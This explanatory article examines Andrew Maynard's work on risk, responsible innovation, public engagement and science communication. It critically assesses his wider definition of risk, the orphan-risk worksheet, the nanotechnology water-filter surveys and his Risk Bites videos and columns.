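# Andrew Maynard on responsible innovation, public engagement and science communication

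## Andrew Maynard's career and definition of risk

Andrew Maynard is a physicist and writer at Arizona State University (ASU) who works on how societies take up powerful new technologies. Maynard's early research was on workplace safety, particularly the fine particles that workers breathe in. This work led to a prominent role in debates in the 2000s over the safety of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at a scale of billionths of a metre. Maynard later turned to gene editing, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence (AI). Maynard argues that experts and developers should not decide alone what happens with such technologies. This argument starts from a much wider definition of risk than the one regulators use, which Maynard extends to threats to a person's job, identity or beliefs, as well as their health.

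### Career

Maynard studied physics at the University of Birmingham, spent two years as a management trainee at a water company, and then took a doctorate in aerosol physics at Cambridge in 1992. An aerosol is a cloud of fine particles suspended in a gas, such as welding fume in air, and the thesis was about collecting and analysing the smallest of these particles. Maynard then went into government safety research. Maynard's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists seven years at the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, followed by five at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies work-related illness and injury for the US government.

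Maynard's knowledge of tiny airborne particles became useful as companies started to manufacture them deliberately. From 2005 to 2010 Maynard was chief science advisor to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. In *Safe handling of nanotechnology* (2006), Maynard and thirteen co-authors set out five "grand challenges" for safety research over the following 15 years. Maynard's most cited paper is a 2008 pilot study in which carbon nanotubes, thin hollow fibres of carbon, did asbestos-like damage when researchers introduced them into the abdominal cavities of mice. The later interest in beliefs and identity therefore comes from someone who takes toxicology seriously, and Maynard (2009) had already called both risk research and public engagement "key" to the future of nanotechnology.

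In 2010 Maynard moved to the University of Michigan to direct its Risk Science Center, and in August 2015 to Arizona State University (ASU) to direct the Risk Innovation Lab. Maynard's chair, in "advanced technology transitions", was still in ASU's School for the Future of Innovation in Society at the end of 2025 and is now in its Thunderbird School of Global Management. The Future of Being Human initiative, which Maynard has directed since 2022, became affiliated with Thunderbird in August 2026, according to ASU's *Future of Being Human moves to the Thunderbird School of Global Management*. Maynard has also written for general readers, made the YouTube series Risk Bites and, in 2025, published a book on AI with Jeffrey Abbott.

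### Hazard and exposure

Conventional risk assessment combines hazard, meaning how harmful something can be, with the likelihood of exposure, meaning contact with people or the environment. Poison in a locked cabinet is a serious hazard but poses very little risk while the cabinet stays locked.

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses a new weedkiller, it follows a four-step procedure that the National Research Council set out in 1983. Its assessors first ask whether the chemical can cause harms such as cancer or birth defects. They then work out how the likelihood and severity of the harm change with the dose. Next they estimate how much of the chemical people take in, whether from the air, through their work or from treated surfaces. The last step, risk characterization, combines these findings into a judgement about the risk.

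Suppose, for example, that animals show no ill effects at doses of up to 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Assessors commonly divide such a figure by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people, which gives a limit of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day. The product passes if the farmworkers who handle the weedkiller most take in 0.02 milligrams, a fifth of the limit, and fails if they take in 0.3. If it fails, the EPA can change where and how farmers may use the product, and it refuses permission if no such change is enough.

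The procedure is useful because it lets assessors compare two weedkillers on the same scale, and because a critic who doubts the result can repeat the animal study or measure the farmworkers' exposure again.

### Risk as a threat to value

Maynard teaches this method and has practised it, but thinks it "runs out of steam really fast" when uncertainty is deep or when people disagree about what matters. In a podcast conversation with Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy at University College London, Maynard instead defined risk as a threat to something of value. This may be health or the environment, but also a job, a sense of purpose, a religion or a worldview (Future of Life Institute, *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, 2017).

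The weedkiller that passed could be introduced in a district where several hundred families live by weeding fields by hand, and within two seasons the farmers could stop needing them. Even if nobody fell ill and the assessors' finding of low risk remained correct, the weedkiller would have been a serious risk from the start on Maynard's definition, because it threatened the families' income and perhaps their standing in the district.

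The farmers see the matter differently, since the product cuts their costs. Maynard's definition covers their concerns too. Maynard (2016) points out in *How risky is it not to develop emerging technologies?* that people also care about value they do not have yet, so failing to develop a technology can itself be a risk. Keeping the weedkiller off the market would threaten the farmers' future savings. In the same essay, Maynard includes livelihood, along with health and wealth, among the things that conventional approaches to risk can more or less handle. An economist could add up the weeders' lost wages, for example. The wider definition mainly adds their other losses, such as the damage to a weeder's self-worth.

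A regulator might reply that nobody ever thought a toxicity test settled everything, and ask why lost work must be called a risk. The EPA begins its human health assessments with a planning stage in which its staff talk to "other interested parties or stakeholders", and it treats managing a risk as separate from assessing it. Officials could therefore listen to the weeders without calling lost work a risk.

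Maynard's answer in the podcast was that people define risk in ways that suit them. He imagined a drug that has few side effects but that only the rich can afford. If "risk" means side effects, the drug's maker can call it low-risk with a clear conscience, and the question of who gets it never comes up. Stilgoe agreed and added that the definition of risk tends to determine what society is "allowed to think about", while innovators keep control of how benefits are defined. This argument about who sets the agenda is reasonable, but it rests on a hypothetical case and doesn't show how often the narrow definition keeps a concern out of a decision.

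Under the wider definition, risks no longer share a common scale. An intake of 0.02 milligrams is less than a limit of 0.1, but no unit measures both a weeder's loss of purpose and a farmer's savings. Asking the two of them will not produce one, since each has a reason to exaggerate. Threats to beliefs are even harder to compare, because a decision that protects one person's deeply held belief may threaten another's. Maynard admits that such threats "aren't easy to capture" and that they sometimes conflict. The definition helps people see these conflicts but includes no rule for settling them.

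Daniel Sarewitz, a science policy scholar and colleague of Maynard's at ASU, offers a partial defence. In Fronteras Desk's *ASU Experts Weigh The Risks Of Innovation*, he observes that a risk figure never settles what to do, because somebody must still judge whether reducing the risk is worth the cost. That is true, so both definitions involve value judgements, but at different points. People who accept the 0.02 figure can argue about what to do with it, while those who disagree about how much the weeders stand to lose have to argue about that first.

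Stilgoe had a different complaint, that even the wide definition leaves something out. Technologies also change the world when they go right, and they typically help the better off most. Maynard replied that an inequality is itself a threat to something important to someone. Stilgoe was not satisfied, and said that calling inequality a social risk "isn't quite getting there". Stilgoe seems to have the better of this short, friendly disagreement. If a technology makes everyone a little richer and the rich a great deal richer, it may be hard to find anything that anyone has lost. One can say that they lost equality, but any objection can be turned into a risk that way, and then "risk" means little more than "objection". Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and society, has a related worry about risk analysis in general, and says in Rathenau Instituut's *Sheila Jasanoff* that it nearly always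 accepts a new technology without asking why anyone needs it. Maynard's definition makes it easier to ask who might lose by the weedkiller, but a list of threats could easily miss the question of whether the district needed a new weedkiller.

In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week, Andrew Maynard, Tech Transitions Expert*, Maynard presents the wider definition of risk as one that "complements" conventional risk assessment rather than replacing it. The sensible comparison is therefore between risk assessment alone and risk assessment with a second, looser inquiry.

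### Risk innovation

Maynard uses the term "risk innovation" for new ways of finding and handling risks, especially social ones, that existing frameworks miss. In *Why we need Risk Innovation* (2015), a seminar at CSPO, a science policy centre at ASU, Maynard argued that the tools for assessing and managing risk are in many cases "hopelessly outdated". In Maynard's view, they already work poorly for gene editing and AI, and will work even less well as technologies combine, for instance when someone designs an organism with the help of AI and has the gene editing done through an online service.

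The idea grew out of work with students at Michigan who were starting companies and whose hardest problems were often social or political. Maynard modelled it on the entrepreneur, who creates value that someone will pay for. In *Thinking innovatively about the risks of technology innovation*, Maynard (2016) argues that in the case of risk, the equivalent of a market is the people and organisations that have something of value under threat and "are willing to invest in protecting" it.

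At a Cambridge conference in 2018, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Maynard described risk innovation as "more a mindset than a methodology". The method it does have centres on what Maynard calls orphan risks, which are hard to quantify and easy to ignore, such as damage to trust. Maynard says managers neglect these risks, even when they know about them, because they cannot easily connect spending on them with short-term profit. Maynard's team at Arizona State University (ASU) made a two-page worksheet for addressing these risks, which takes an hour or two to complete. The user writes down what matters to the enterprise, its investors, its customers and the surrounding communities, and matches these values to a list of 18 orphan risks. The user then considers how each threat could become an obstacle and decides what to do next. Seed funding for the Risk Innovation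 Nexus, the programme that promoted these tools, ended in 2020, as Maynard reported in ASU's *Why Risk Innovation is critical to the futures we aspire to* (2020).

Maynard, Oye and colleagues (2024), in *Successfully Bridging Innovation and Application*, tried this approach on biopreservation, a group of techniques for keeping organs, seeds and other living material usable for longer. They held three 90-minute workshops with 17 people from 16 partner organisations of a research centre. Participants had 15 minutes to list what various groups value and another 15 to match those values to orphan risks. The researchers then counted how often each risk came up and converted the counts to a scale of 1 to 10. Five risks scored at least 5 in every workshop: ethics, perception, governance and regulation, reputation and trust, and "black swan" events, meaning unforeseen shocks.

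These scores measure how readily a risk came to mind, not how large it is. The researchers call the process intentionally subjective and say that they did not design the study to show that the approach improves outcomes. All the participants belonged to the centre's partner organisations, so they were guessing when they listed what "communities" value.

The tool is also narrower than the definition of risk behind it. In the worksheet, a threat to a community matters largely because it may become a barrier to the enterprise. If one group of hand weeders can organise a boycott and another will quietly leave the district, both face the same risk under the definition from the podcast. But a company using the worksheet has good reason to worry about the boycott and much less reason to worry about the departure, though it will at least have had to list the weeders. Maynard hopes for a "win-win"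 between companies and society, and sometimes there will be one, but there may not be for the weeders who leave quietly.

### Responsible innovation, public engagement and the deficit model

Responsible innovation is the practice of anticipating a technology's effects and letting affected people influence its direction while it is still in development. David Collingridge pointed out in a 1980 book that a technology is easiest to regulate early, before economic interests become established, which is also when people know least about what might go wrong. In the Fronteras Desk report, Sarewitz gives the example of the car. Nobody knew in 1910 what engines would do to the climate, and a billion people now drive and can't simply be told to stop. Maynard accepts that developers cannot wait until they understand every risk, and asks them to look for problems early and adapt as they learn. Stilgoe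 adds that anticipation is a way of preparing for the future, so a wrong prediction does not make it a failure.

Public engagement is a two-way exchange in which people outside the expert community can influence decisions. A company that publishes its safety data informs the public, but engages it only if people's responses can change the product or the plan. Maynard acknowledges in the Future of Life Institute podcast that a developer who engages early will sometimes have to change direction. Stakeholder engagement may be different. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in a decision, including an organised group, so a meeting of stakeholders, like the biopreservation workshops, need not include any members of the general public.

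The deficit model assumes that people object to a technology because they lack knowledge, so more information will win them over. Suppose the hand weeders protest and the weedkiller company sends a toxicologist to the village hall with the dose figures. The weeders may follow the whole explanation and still protest, because they never thought the product would poison them. Someone who equates risk with hazard and exposure will think they have failed to understand. On Maynard's definition, they understand the risk to themselves quite well, and the company has missed something. Information still has its uses, since the dose figures can help a villager who is afraid of being poisoned judge the danger.

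## Why Maynard wants the public involved in decisions about new technology

Maynard often hears the deficit model from developers. They say that their product works and is safe, but that the public isn't scientifically literate enough to see this and may reject it. In *Frankenstein foods, nanotech and the trouble with communicating technology*, a 2016 essay for the World Economic Forum, Maynard admits some sympathy with this view but calls it "dangerously misleading".

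Maynard gives four reasons for involving the public. Developers define risk in ways that suit them. Experts guess what worries the public instead of asking. People with no technical training can still judge how a technology would affect their lives. And developers who ignore them make worse decisions and meet more resistance later.

### Who defines the risk

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Maynard used an imaginary expensive drug as an example of a convenient definition, but also described real conversations with technologists who worried about where AI was heading. They were convinced they could solve the problems without telling anybody else, and afraid that telling the public would get in the way of their research.

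A few conversations are weak evidence about developers in general. Maynard also cites *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European report on cases from roughly the past century in which innovators missed or deliberately ignored signs of harm. The report is better evidence, but a collection of failures can't show how common failure is. Regulators also missed some of the warnings.

Maynard's case for public involvement also depends on the claim that experts of any kind are poor judges of what other people care about. Without that claim, someone could conclude from developers' bias only that they need stricter regulators, since independent toxicologists have no product to sell and know more toxicology than the public does.

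### Guessing at public opinion

Maynard's favourite story about such guesswork concerns *Prey*, a 2002 thriller by Michael Crichton in which nanotechnology runs out of control. Maynard was then part of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, and remembers people there worrying deeply that the book would destroy public trust. They worried more when 20th Century Fox bought the film rights. But no strong backlash followed, and nobody made the film.

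Home water filters offer a more systematic test. Some contain nanomaterials, such as tiny silver particles that kill microbes. In a two-page commentary, *Are assumptions of consumer views impeding nano-based water treatment technologies?*, Maynard and Kidd (2018) asked whether manufacturers were second-guessing their customers. That summer Justin Kidd, an engineering doctoral student at ASU, surveyed companies and consumers with Maynard and Paul Westerhoff, Kidd's supervisor. The fullest account of the survey is in Kidd's (2020) dissertation, *Environmental, Human Health, and Societal Impacts of Nanosilver and Ionic Silver*.

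For the company survey, the researchers emailed 300 US water-treatment firms and received 65 completed questionnaires. Of the respondents, 57% were concerned or very concerned that public perceptions would affect the long-term prospects of filters with nanomaterials. When asked about the main barrier to treating drinking water with silver nanomaterials, 42% chose consumer perception and acceptance, 23% chose cost, and 17% chose risks to health and the environment. The published version, *Survey of industrial perceptions for the use of nanomaterials* (2021), lists costs and public perceptions as the companies' dominant concerns.

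For the consumer survey, published as *Public perceptions for the use of nanomaterials for in-home drinking water purification* (2020), researchers put 18 questions online to 1,623 adults in four large US cities and rural northern Arizona. More than half had never heard of nanomaterials. When asked whether they would use a filter containing them, 23% said they would not want to drink the water, 20% were hesitant, 42% were unsure and 16% were willing, some with reservations. The researchers later asked under what conditions people would buy such a filter, and 16% said they would choose a competitor whatever the price or performance. The other 84% picked a condition, most often the same performance at half the price. But the question had no "don't know" option, so some of them may have been less open to buying than their answers suggest.

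The companies were partly right to expect people to worry more as nanomaterials came closer to the tap. Consumers rated drinking-water treatment as the most worrying of eight uses, ahead of baby products and food. Other experts did not pick up on this concern. In *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology*, a study of expert opinion, water filtration came out as high in benefits and low in risk, although some of those experts had poor countries in mind, where clean water is scarce.

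The companies' clearest mistake was misjudging what buyers want to know. They ranked the risks of nanomaterials last among six kinds of information. Consumers could tick as many kinds as they wanted, and by adding up the combinations Kidd reports, we find that 47% asked about risks, about as many as asked about benefits. A manufacturer who followed the industry's guess would leave out something that nearly half of its customers want to know. This is modest support for Maynard's advice to ask the public.

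The surveys give much less evidence about whether information would win people over. About 64% of consumers said that learning more would definitely or probably change their opinion. Yet Kidd also reports that 65% of people with prior knowledge of nanomaterials were unwilling to drink the water, compared with 10% of people without it. Those two figures imply that 36% of the whole sample was unwilling, but only 23% had refused. "Prior knowledge" also included having heard the word and forgotten what it meant. A different survey, reported by ChemistryViews, found that people who know more about nanomaterials tend to worry less.

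There are other reasons to treat the survey with caution. Only seven of the 1,623 consumers were in the oldest age group, nobody had to spend any money, and a centre that develops nanotechnology for water treatment funded the work. Respondents could only choose from answers the researchers had written and had no influence over any filter, so the survey was market research rather than public engagement.

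### Judging a technology without understanding it

In the 2016 essay, Maynard writes that most people on the street probably couldn't explain gene editing accurately, and neither could most people in a randomly chosen department of a top university. Outside our own field, we are all "the public". Maynard thinks that scientific understanding is a poor guide to who can contribute to a responsible decision, and that it matters more whether people can understand how the technology might affect them.

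This seems right for many questions. Parents don't need to know how a school's facial recognition system works to object to a camera following their children all day. There is also some evidence that people turn to social questions like this when they get the chance. Harthorn (2018), summarising public deliberations in the US and Britain on nanotechnology for energy and health, reports that participants thought more about benefits than risks, and that social questions outweighed technological ones even when they discussed risk.

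But some implications depend on technical facts. Whether a filter leaks silver into the water matters a great deal to the person drinking it, who can't find out at home. The parents may also want to know whether anyone could steal the pictures. Maynard accepts this and says that engagement requires clear and trustworthy information about risks and benefits, including who gains and who loses. The claim is best understood as a division of labour, in which experts estimate how much silver leaks and the people who drink the water help decide whether the filter is worth having. The deliberations show that people can discuss such questions, but not that they reach better answers than experts would.

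### Nanotechnology as a precedent

Genetically modified (GM) crops, which met fierce opposition in Europe in the 1990s, are the usual example of later resistance. Maynard and Sean Dudley (2023), in The Conversation, present nanotechnology as the field where people learned from this. Campaign groups such as Friends of the Earth disputed assurances that nanotechnology was safe, and extremists targeted researchers with bombs. Some people feared that tiny robots would turn all matter on Earth into copies of themselves, a result called "gray goo".

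Maynard and Dudley write that the National Nanotechnology Initiative responded by bringing researchers and companies together with activists, educators and policymakers to plan for the technology's risks and benefits. In 2003 the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act wrote a commitment to broad participation into US law. Federally funded centres followed, including one at ASU, along with technical standards and work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Maynard and Dudley credit these efforts with laying the foundation for nanotechnology to thrive. Maynard took part in the work he praises, as co-chair of the government's working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental implications in 2004 and 2005.

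It is hard to tell whether the consultation caused the calm, because most people may never have noticed nanotechnology. EPA's *Public Involvement Network News* reported a 2007 poll in which Americans' awareness of it remained low. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Educating and Informing Consumers About Applications of Nanotechnology to Food Products*, Julia Moore of the Woodrow Wilson Center said that most Americans had yet to form an opinion on its use in food. And 15 years after the act, more than half of the people in the water-filter survey had never heard of nanomaterials. People don't campaign against something they haven't heard of, and a really broad public consultation would probably have made more of them aware of nanotechnology.

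The products were also undramatic. *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology* reports one industry expert's view that people don't think about nanoparticles in their tennis rackets, but start to think of risks when the particles are in food. In 2006, a large survey by US and British researchers, *Consumers neutral on risks, benefits of nano*, found that Americans rated nanotechnology as less risky than herbicides or food preservatives. Maynard's own story about *Prey* is consistent with this. The novel came out the year before the act, when much of the system for consulting the public did not yet exist, and the feared backlash still didn't happen.

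Maynard could reply that consultation worked by preventing accidents. If better standards for handling carbon nanotubes prevented a scandal like the one over asbestos, they also prevented the event most likely to draw public attention. This is plausible, but much of the credit would then belong to safety research and to the officials, scientists and campaigners who took part. Maynard and Dudley write mostly about "experts and stakeholders". Nanotechnology is a fairly encouraging precedent for consulting a wide range of organised groups, but a weak one for involving the general public.

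### The business case and the democratic case

In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Maynard argued that "from a purely business sense" a company cannot ignore the society it wants to sell to, because people who dislike a technology, or the way it was introduced, will obstruct it. In 2007, according to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Nanotechnology*, he had already warned a presidential advisory council that products with unclear benefits and uncertain risks would be "a hard sell". Stilgoe, by contrast, said that if choices about technology are political, the solution is to democratise them and take some of the control away from innovators.

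Stilgoe and Guston, in *Responsible research and innovation*, distinguish three reasons for public participation. It may be good in itself, it may build trust and make decisions easier to carry out, or it may produce better decisions. Maynard's business case rests mainly on the second reason and partly on the third, while Stilgoe's argument is closer to the first. In practice, Maynard and Stilgoe often recommend the same kind of meeting, but they disagree about whom to invite, who makes the decision and whether that decision can be to reject the technology.

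Like the risk innovation worksheet, the business case for public engagement gives companies more reason to listen to hand weeders who might organise a boycott than to those who would leave quietly. Under the democratic case, both groups have an equal claim to be heard, and those who would leave quietly may need more help to exercise it.

When Maynard and Stilgoe discussed self-driving cars, they differed over who should make the decisions. Maynard, who lived where Google and Uber were testing theirs, was impatient for the technology to improve and wanted developers to form partnerships with the authorities and affected communities. Stilgoe wanted governments to take control, as they once did with public transport, and wanted people to work out first what the cars should be for. If a city's residents decided that the cars should mainly serve disabled people and places without buses, a company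 following Maynard's advice might add a few routes serving them to a profitable service in the centre. Under Stilgoe's approach, the city could make those routes a condition of running any service.

Maynard does not treat engagement purely as a sales technique, and said in the same conversation that technologists must give up some control. But Maynard was interested in how to do a technology better, rather than in "do we, don't we", and engagement meant accepting that a developer's vision might be "pulled back a little bit" to make it more successful in the long term. A democratic process must also be able to stop the technology altogether.

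One of Maynard's own remarks exposes a further weakness in the business case. Asked whether telling people about risks would stop research, he said that most of the time the public "don't care about these things", and called GM organisms a very unusual example. That is reassuring for a nervous developer, but it also means that a company can usually get away with skipping public engagement. The democratic case still gives such a company a reason to consult the public.

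### Organ and tissue preservation

*Anticipating Biopreservation Technologies that Pause Biological Time* warns that US authorities are not ready to oversee new biopreservation techniques. For instance, several regulators share responsibility for organ transplants, but it isn't clear who would govern the long-term storage and "reanimation" of an organ. The paper calls for extensive consultation, including with patients and the broader public.

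Maynard has sat on the ethics and public policy panel of a US biopreservation research centre since 2020. Maynard and colleagues held risk innovation workshops with the centre's partner organisations, but these were much narrower than the consultation the paper calls for. Insiders had to guess at outsiders' views, which is what Maynard criticises developers for doing. Patients, for example, could have said for themselves whether they would accept a kidney stored for five years.

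### Does engagement change anything?

Critics often say that engagement is a way to win acceptance for decisions already made. Stilgoe and Guston cite the argument that the deficit model has survived in a new form, in which institutions try to correct the public's lack of trust instead of its lack of knowledge, but still treat the public as the problem. Stilgoe and Guston warn that responsible innovation could likewise become a new label for business as usual.

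Some of Maynard's writing is open to this criticism. In the 2016 essay, he criticizes the idea that the public is a barrier, but ends by promising "substantial tech innovation dividends" to developers who treat people as partners. The partnership can still be genuine, depending on which decisions are open when the meeting starts. If the weedkiller company asks villagers when to spray but has already signed the sales contracts, it is managing their reaction. The villagers have some influence if their answers could keep the product out of the district or secure part of the farmers' savings for the weeders.

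The other common objection is that engagement rarely changes a decision. In *The use of public engagement for technological innovation*, a review for the British government, d'Angelo, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) examined recent research and ten cases. The most often reported effect was greater awareness and understanding. They found several instances where engagement influenced policy, regulation or ethics, but only limited instances where it influenced companies' business models or whether people adopted a technology. Few organisers had formally evaluated their work, so the effects of many exercises are unknown.

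The clearest success among the ten cases was in Taiwan, where taxi drivers were in dispute with Uber drivers. People proposed solutions on a platform called vTaiwan and voted on one another's proposals, and the software helped identify where they agreed. The resulting requirements for taxis and Uber cars became law. In another case, the European Union used the results of a citizen consultation to write part of its research programme for 2018 to 2020. An online game about the moral dilemmas of self-driving cars collected 40 million decisions but led to no formal outcome. D'Angelo and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had acted on the recommendations from a series of dialogues about nanotechnology.

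The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often engagement succeeds. In both successes, the results went to a public body that was able and willing to act on them, and d'Angelo and colleagues conclude that influence on policy typically requires such support. These successes counter the claim that engagement never changes anything, but the business case is harder to support because the evidence is thinnest on what companies do.

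Even a well-run process reaches few people, and Maynard concedes in the 2016 essay that most are too busy to take part. The essay recommends working with organisations that specialise in bringing different groups together. For people who don't take part, Maynard wants better information, aimed at "casual learners", curious people who look things up on their own. This may help them judge a new technology and may draw some of them into a consultation, but it doesn't by itself give them a say in what developers do.

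## How Maynard communicates science through Risk Bites, The Conversation and Slate

Maynard thinks a science communicator should give people information they can use and let them make up their own minds. Since 2012 he has tried to do this for casual learners with a YouTube channel called Risk Bites, and he has written dozens of articles for outlets such as The Conversation and Slate. This work reaches a lot of people for a professor's side project, but there is little evidence of what they learn from it.

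### The communicator's role

In the University of Michigan's *Expert Voice Q&A*, part of an online course, Maynard says his role "isn't to tell people how to think or what to believe". He wants to move useful knowledge from the people who have it to the people who can use it. He also wants communicators to listen, admit the limits of their expertise and change their ideas when they learn something from the audience. He is wary of marketing techniques that make a message memorable, because they can easily turn into manipulation.

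A toxicologist who followed this advice in the weeders' village hall would explain the dose figures and ask the weeders what worried them, without urging anyone to accept the weedkiller.

However, Maynard and Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, argue that even the choice of what information to share involves the communicator's values (*What does research say about how to effectively communicate about science?*, 2016). They use vaccination as an example. Scientists can document what happens to public health when fewer people get vaccinated, but whether to make vaccination compulsory is a political question that scientists alone can't answer.

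This suggests a workable version of Maynard's rule, in which the communicator is firm about the evidence and leaves the decision to others. The communicator still strongly influences what people discuss. If the toxicologist brings only dose figures, the meeting will probably be about poisoning, and lost work may never come up.

Maynard and Scheufele served on the committee behind the National Academies' *Communicating Science Effectively* (2017), which describes science communication as more complex than translating jargon into plain language. The National Academies also note that few scientists have had formal training in it. In their article on the draft report, Maynard and Scheufele reject the deficit model but admit that social scientists have not yet given communicators concrete, evidence-based advice. Good communicators learn from others, from professional training and often from trial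 and error. The committee wanted communicators to test whether their work is effective, since people often communicate first and evaluate later.

Maynard doesn't expect information to settle arguments. He told Grist, an environmental magazine, that evidence does not sway people in debates about climate change, and that smarter people are better at arguing against the evidence. In ASU Now's *ASU prof hosts video contest to bolster science communication*, he says that people who have already decided what to do will "cherry-pick" information to justify it. The videos are for people who want to make an informed decision. This aim is realistic but limits the audience, because few people outside science regularly seek out scientific information, according to the National Academies.

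### Making a Risk Bites video

Maynard had little interest in YouTube until 2011, when his teenage children persuaded him to go with them to VidCon, a convention for online video makers. There he came across people like Henry Reich, whose channel MinutePhysics explains physics with simple drawings. As he told Grist, Maynard considered himself "absolutely hopeless" in front of a camera, so he liked the idea of filming a whiteboard instead. In *Open Access Academics*, Maynard (2012) called Risk Bites a personal experiment in connecting academics with an "educational counterculture" that wanted to learn on its own terms.

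*How to Succeed as an Academic on YouTube*, Maynard (2021), gives the fullest description of the method, in eight steps. Maynard picks one narrow topic and writes a script that lasts three to five minutes, reading it aloud as he edits and cutting everything inessential. He sketches a storyboard, then records the voiceover and adds music. Next he films himself drawing each scene on the whiteboard, mostly with stick figures, simple shapes and a few words. When he edits the video, he speeds up the drawing or inserts still pictures to match the images to the voice. He then adds titles and credits and checks several times for mistakes. Finally he posts the video with captions, links to further material and keywords that help people find it.

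Each video takes him 10 to 15 hours. His 2014 video *5 Things Worth Knowing about Ebola* took about 12 hours from first idea to publication. But Maynard already knew a great deal about risk and had practised the technique. A student learning it needed about 40 hours for each video, he told Grist.

Maynard also tried to get other scientists to make videos. He set up a second channel, Science Showcase, where they could post them, and ran two-and-a-half-day workshops where beginners learned to make a simple video on a phone. In 2017 he held a contest with a $2,000 prize. Researchers told him they were too busy or that it was too difficult, which is a reasonable objection if a beginner needs 40 hours to make four minutes of video. He described the idea to ASU Now as "a really hard sell".

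### Who watches, and what they learn

In June 2020, Risk Bites had 15,400 subscribers and 100 public videos with a total of 2.6 million views. According to the most recent figures in Maynard's CV, the channel had 25,963 subscribers, 5.1 million views and 174,800 hours of viewing by 29 December 2024, an average of about two minutes per view. MinutePhysics had more than 5 million subscribers in 2020, but Maynard, unlike its makers, ran his channel alongside a full-time university job.

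Maynard also looked at how much of each video people watched. Over four weeks in May and June 2020, the median for the 50 most-watched videos was 54%, and individual videos ranged from 12% to 82%. As a rough standard, video makers consider around 50% adequate and more than 60 or 70% good.

To give a sense of scale, Maynard compares the channel with a classroom. In the spring of 2020, people were watching Risk Bites for nearly 100 hours a day. A student on a one-credit course spends about 15 hours with the instructor over a 15-week semester, so 100 hours is roughly what seven students get in a whole semester. If viewing continued at that rate every day for 15 weeks, it would equal the teaching time of 735 students. (The figure is 700 without rounding up to seven students first.)

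Maynard gives the channel's exact average viewing time as 97 hours a day between March and June 2020, in the first months of the pandemic, but that rate did not last. If it had, people would have watched about 162,000 more hours by the end of 2024. That would leave only about 13,000 of the channel's 174,800 hours for its first 2.6 million views, or less than 20 seconds per view.

Even at the channel's peak, watching it was very different from taking a class. At two minutes a view, 100 hours of watch time represents 3,000 views, whereas each of the seven students spends 15 hours with the same teacher, who can set work and answer questions. Maynard calls the comparison "crude yet useful" and accepts that watch time is not clearly connected to measurable learning.

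Viewing time is an unreliable measure of whether people understand the Risk Bites video on hazard and risk. One viewer could watch it all and still be unable to say why poison in a locked cabinet poses little risk, while another could understand the point after a minute and stop watching. Researchers could test understanding by asking viewers about the cabinet before the video, just afterwards and again a month later. Maynard reports no such test of Risk Bites, though he calls for more research on how casual learners use YouTube.

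View counts can also mislead. By mid-2020, *What is Nanotechnology* had 574,000 views, while *Ten risks presented by Artificial Intelligence* had 19,000. The nanotechnology video came out in 2016 and the AI video in 2018, so the older one had more time to accumulate views. It was also unusually popular, accounting for more than a fifth of the channel's views. The other 99 videos averaged about 20,000 views each, so the AI video had done about as well as a typical one.

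Maynard counts the AI video as a success because it was among the top YouTube results for "AI risk" or "Ethical AI". He would rather serve the few people who want to know about a subject than compete for views with channels that depend on advertising. That makes sense for a professor with a salary, but search rank is weak evidence that he is serving those people. A video can rank first for a phrase that hardly anyone searches for, and YouTube doesn't reveal how it ranks videos. Maynard also uses software to improve his titles and keywords, so a high rank partly reflects how well he has done that.

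### Writing for The Conversation and Slate

The Conversation publishes articles that academics write with the help of professional editors, and other outlets can republish them for free. Maynard had a column there in 2015 and 2016. Some of his articles, like the one he wrote with Scheufele, explain a body of research. Others, like *Nanoparticles in baby formula: should parents be worried?* (2016), respond to a worry in the news.

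Maynard's CV also lists a Salon article from the same month, *There are microscopic needles in your baby's formula. Just how worried should you be?* This headline is much more frightening than the one in The Conversation. Maynard and Scheufele describe how the word "Frankenfood" can turn people against genetically modified food without telling them anything new about it. "Microscopic needles" could have a similar effect on a parent who reads only the headline, even if the particles really are needle-shaped.

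Maynard wrote for Future Tense, Slate's section on technology and society. It was a partnership between Slate, the think tank New America and ASU, so after 2015 Maynard was writing for a project that his own employer helped to run. This is a reasonable way for a university to reach the public, but it means his articles there are not entirely independent evidence of outside demand for his work.

The Slate articles often start from a film or a question about values. *The True Cost of Stain-Resistant Pants* (2018) draws on *The Man in the White Suit*, a 1951 comedy in which a chemist invents a cloth that never gets dirty or wears out. The mill owners and workers turn against him because the cloth would ruin their trade. They are in much the same position as the hand weeders, and the film makes it easy to see why someone might call lost work a risk.

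*What Do You Think About Scientists Creating Human-Nonhuman Hybrids?* (2016) came out while the US National Institutes of Health was asking for public comments on research that puts human cells into animal embryos. Readers could send the agency their opinions while it was still deciding what research to fund.

### What explaining adds to engagement

Most of Maynard's communication gives people no opportunity like that. In the Risk Bites video *Is public engagement on science a bad idea?*, Maynard asks whether people who aren't scientists should have a say in what science gets done and how society uses it. He made the video to introduce a conference session on engaging the public about synthetic biology, the design and construction of new biological systems. It gave the session a starting question, but people who watched it on YouTube gained no influence over synthetic biology. Another Risk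 Bites video, *Why risk communication is about more than just the science*, calls for conversations about risk that include different concerns and aspirations, but other people have to organise them.

Maynard says in the University of Michigan interview that casual learners "effectively control the conversation", because they can stop watching whenever they like. This gives them some power over the video maker, but none over the technology. They also have limited influence over his choice of subjects. Maynard takes suggestions, but admits that he covers a mixture of what interests him and what he thinks will interest others. Like the developers he criticises, he is partly guessing, though his guesses are easier to correct because he loses only a couple of days' work on an unpopular video.

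The student blog that Maynard started at Michigan, *Mind the Science Gap*, came closer to a two-way exchange. Maynard reports that it ran from 2012 to 2014 and had nearly 400 posts and more than 4,000 comments, or about ten per post. Students could learn from the comments what readers had misunderstood or disagreed with, although the readers were influencing a blog rather than a decision about technology.

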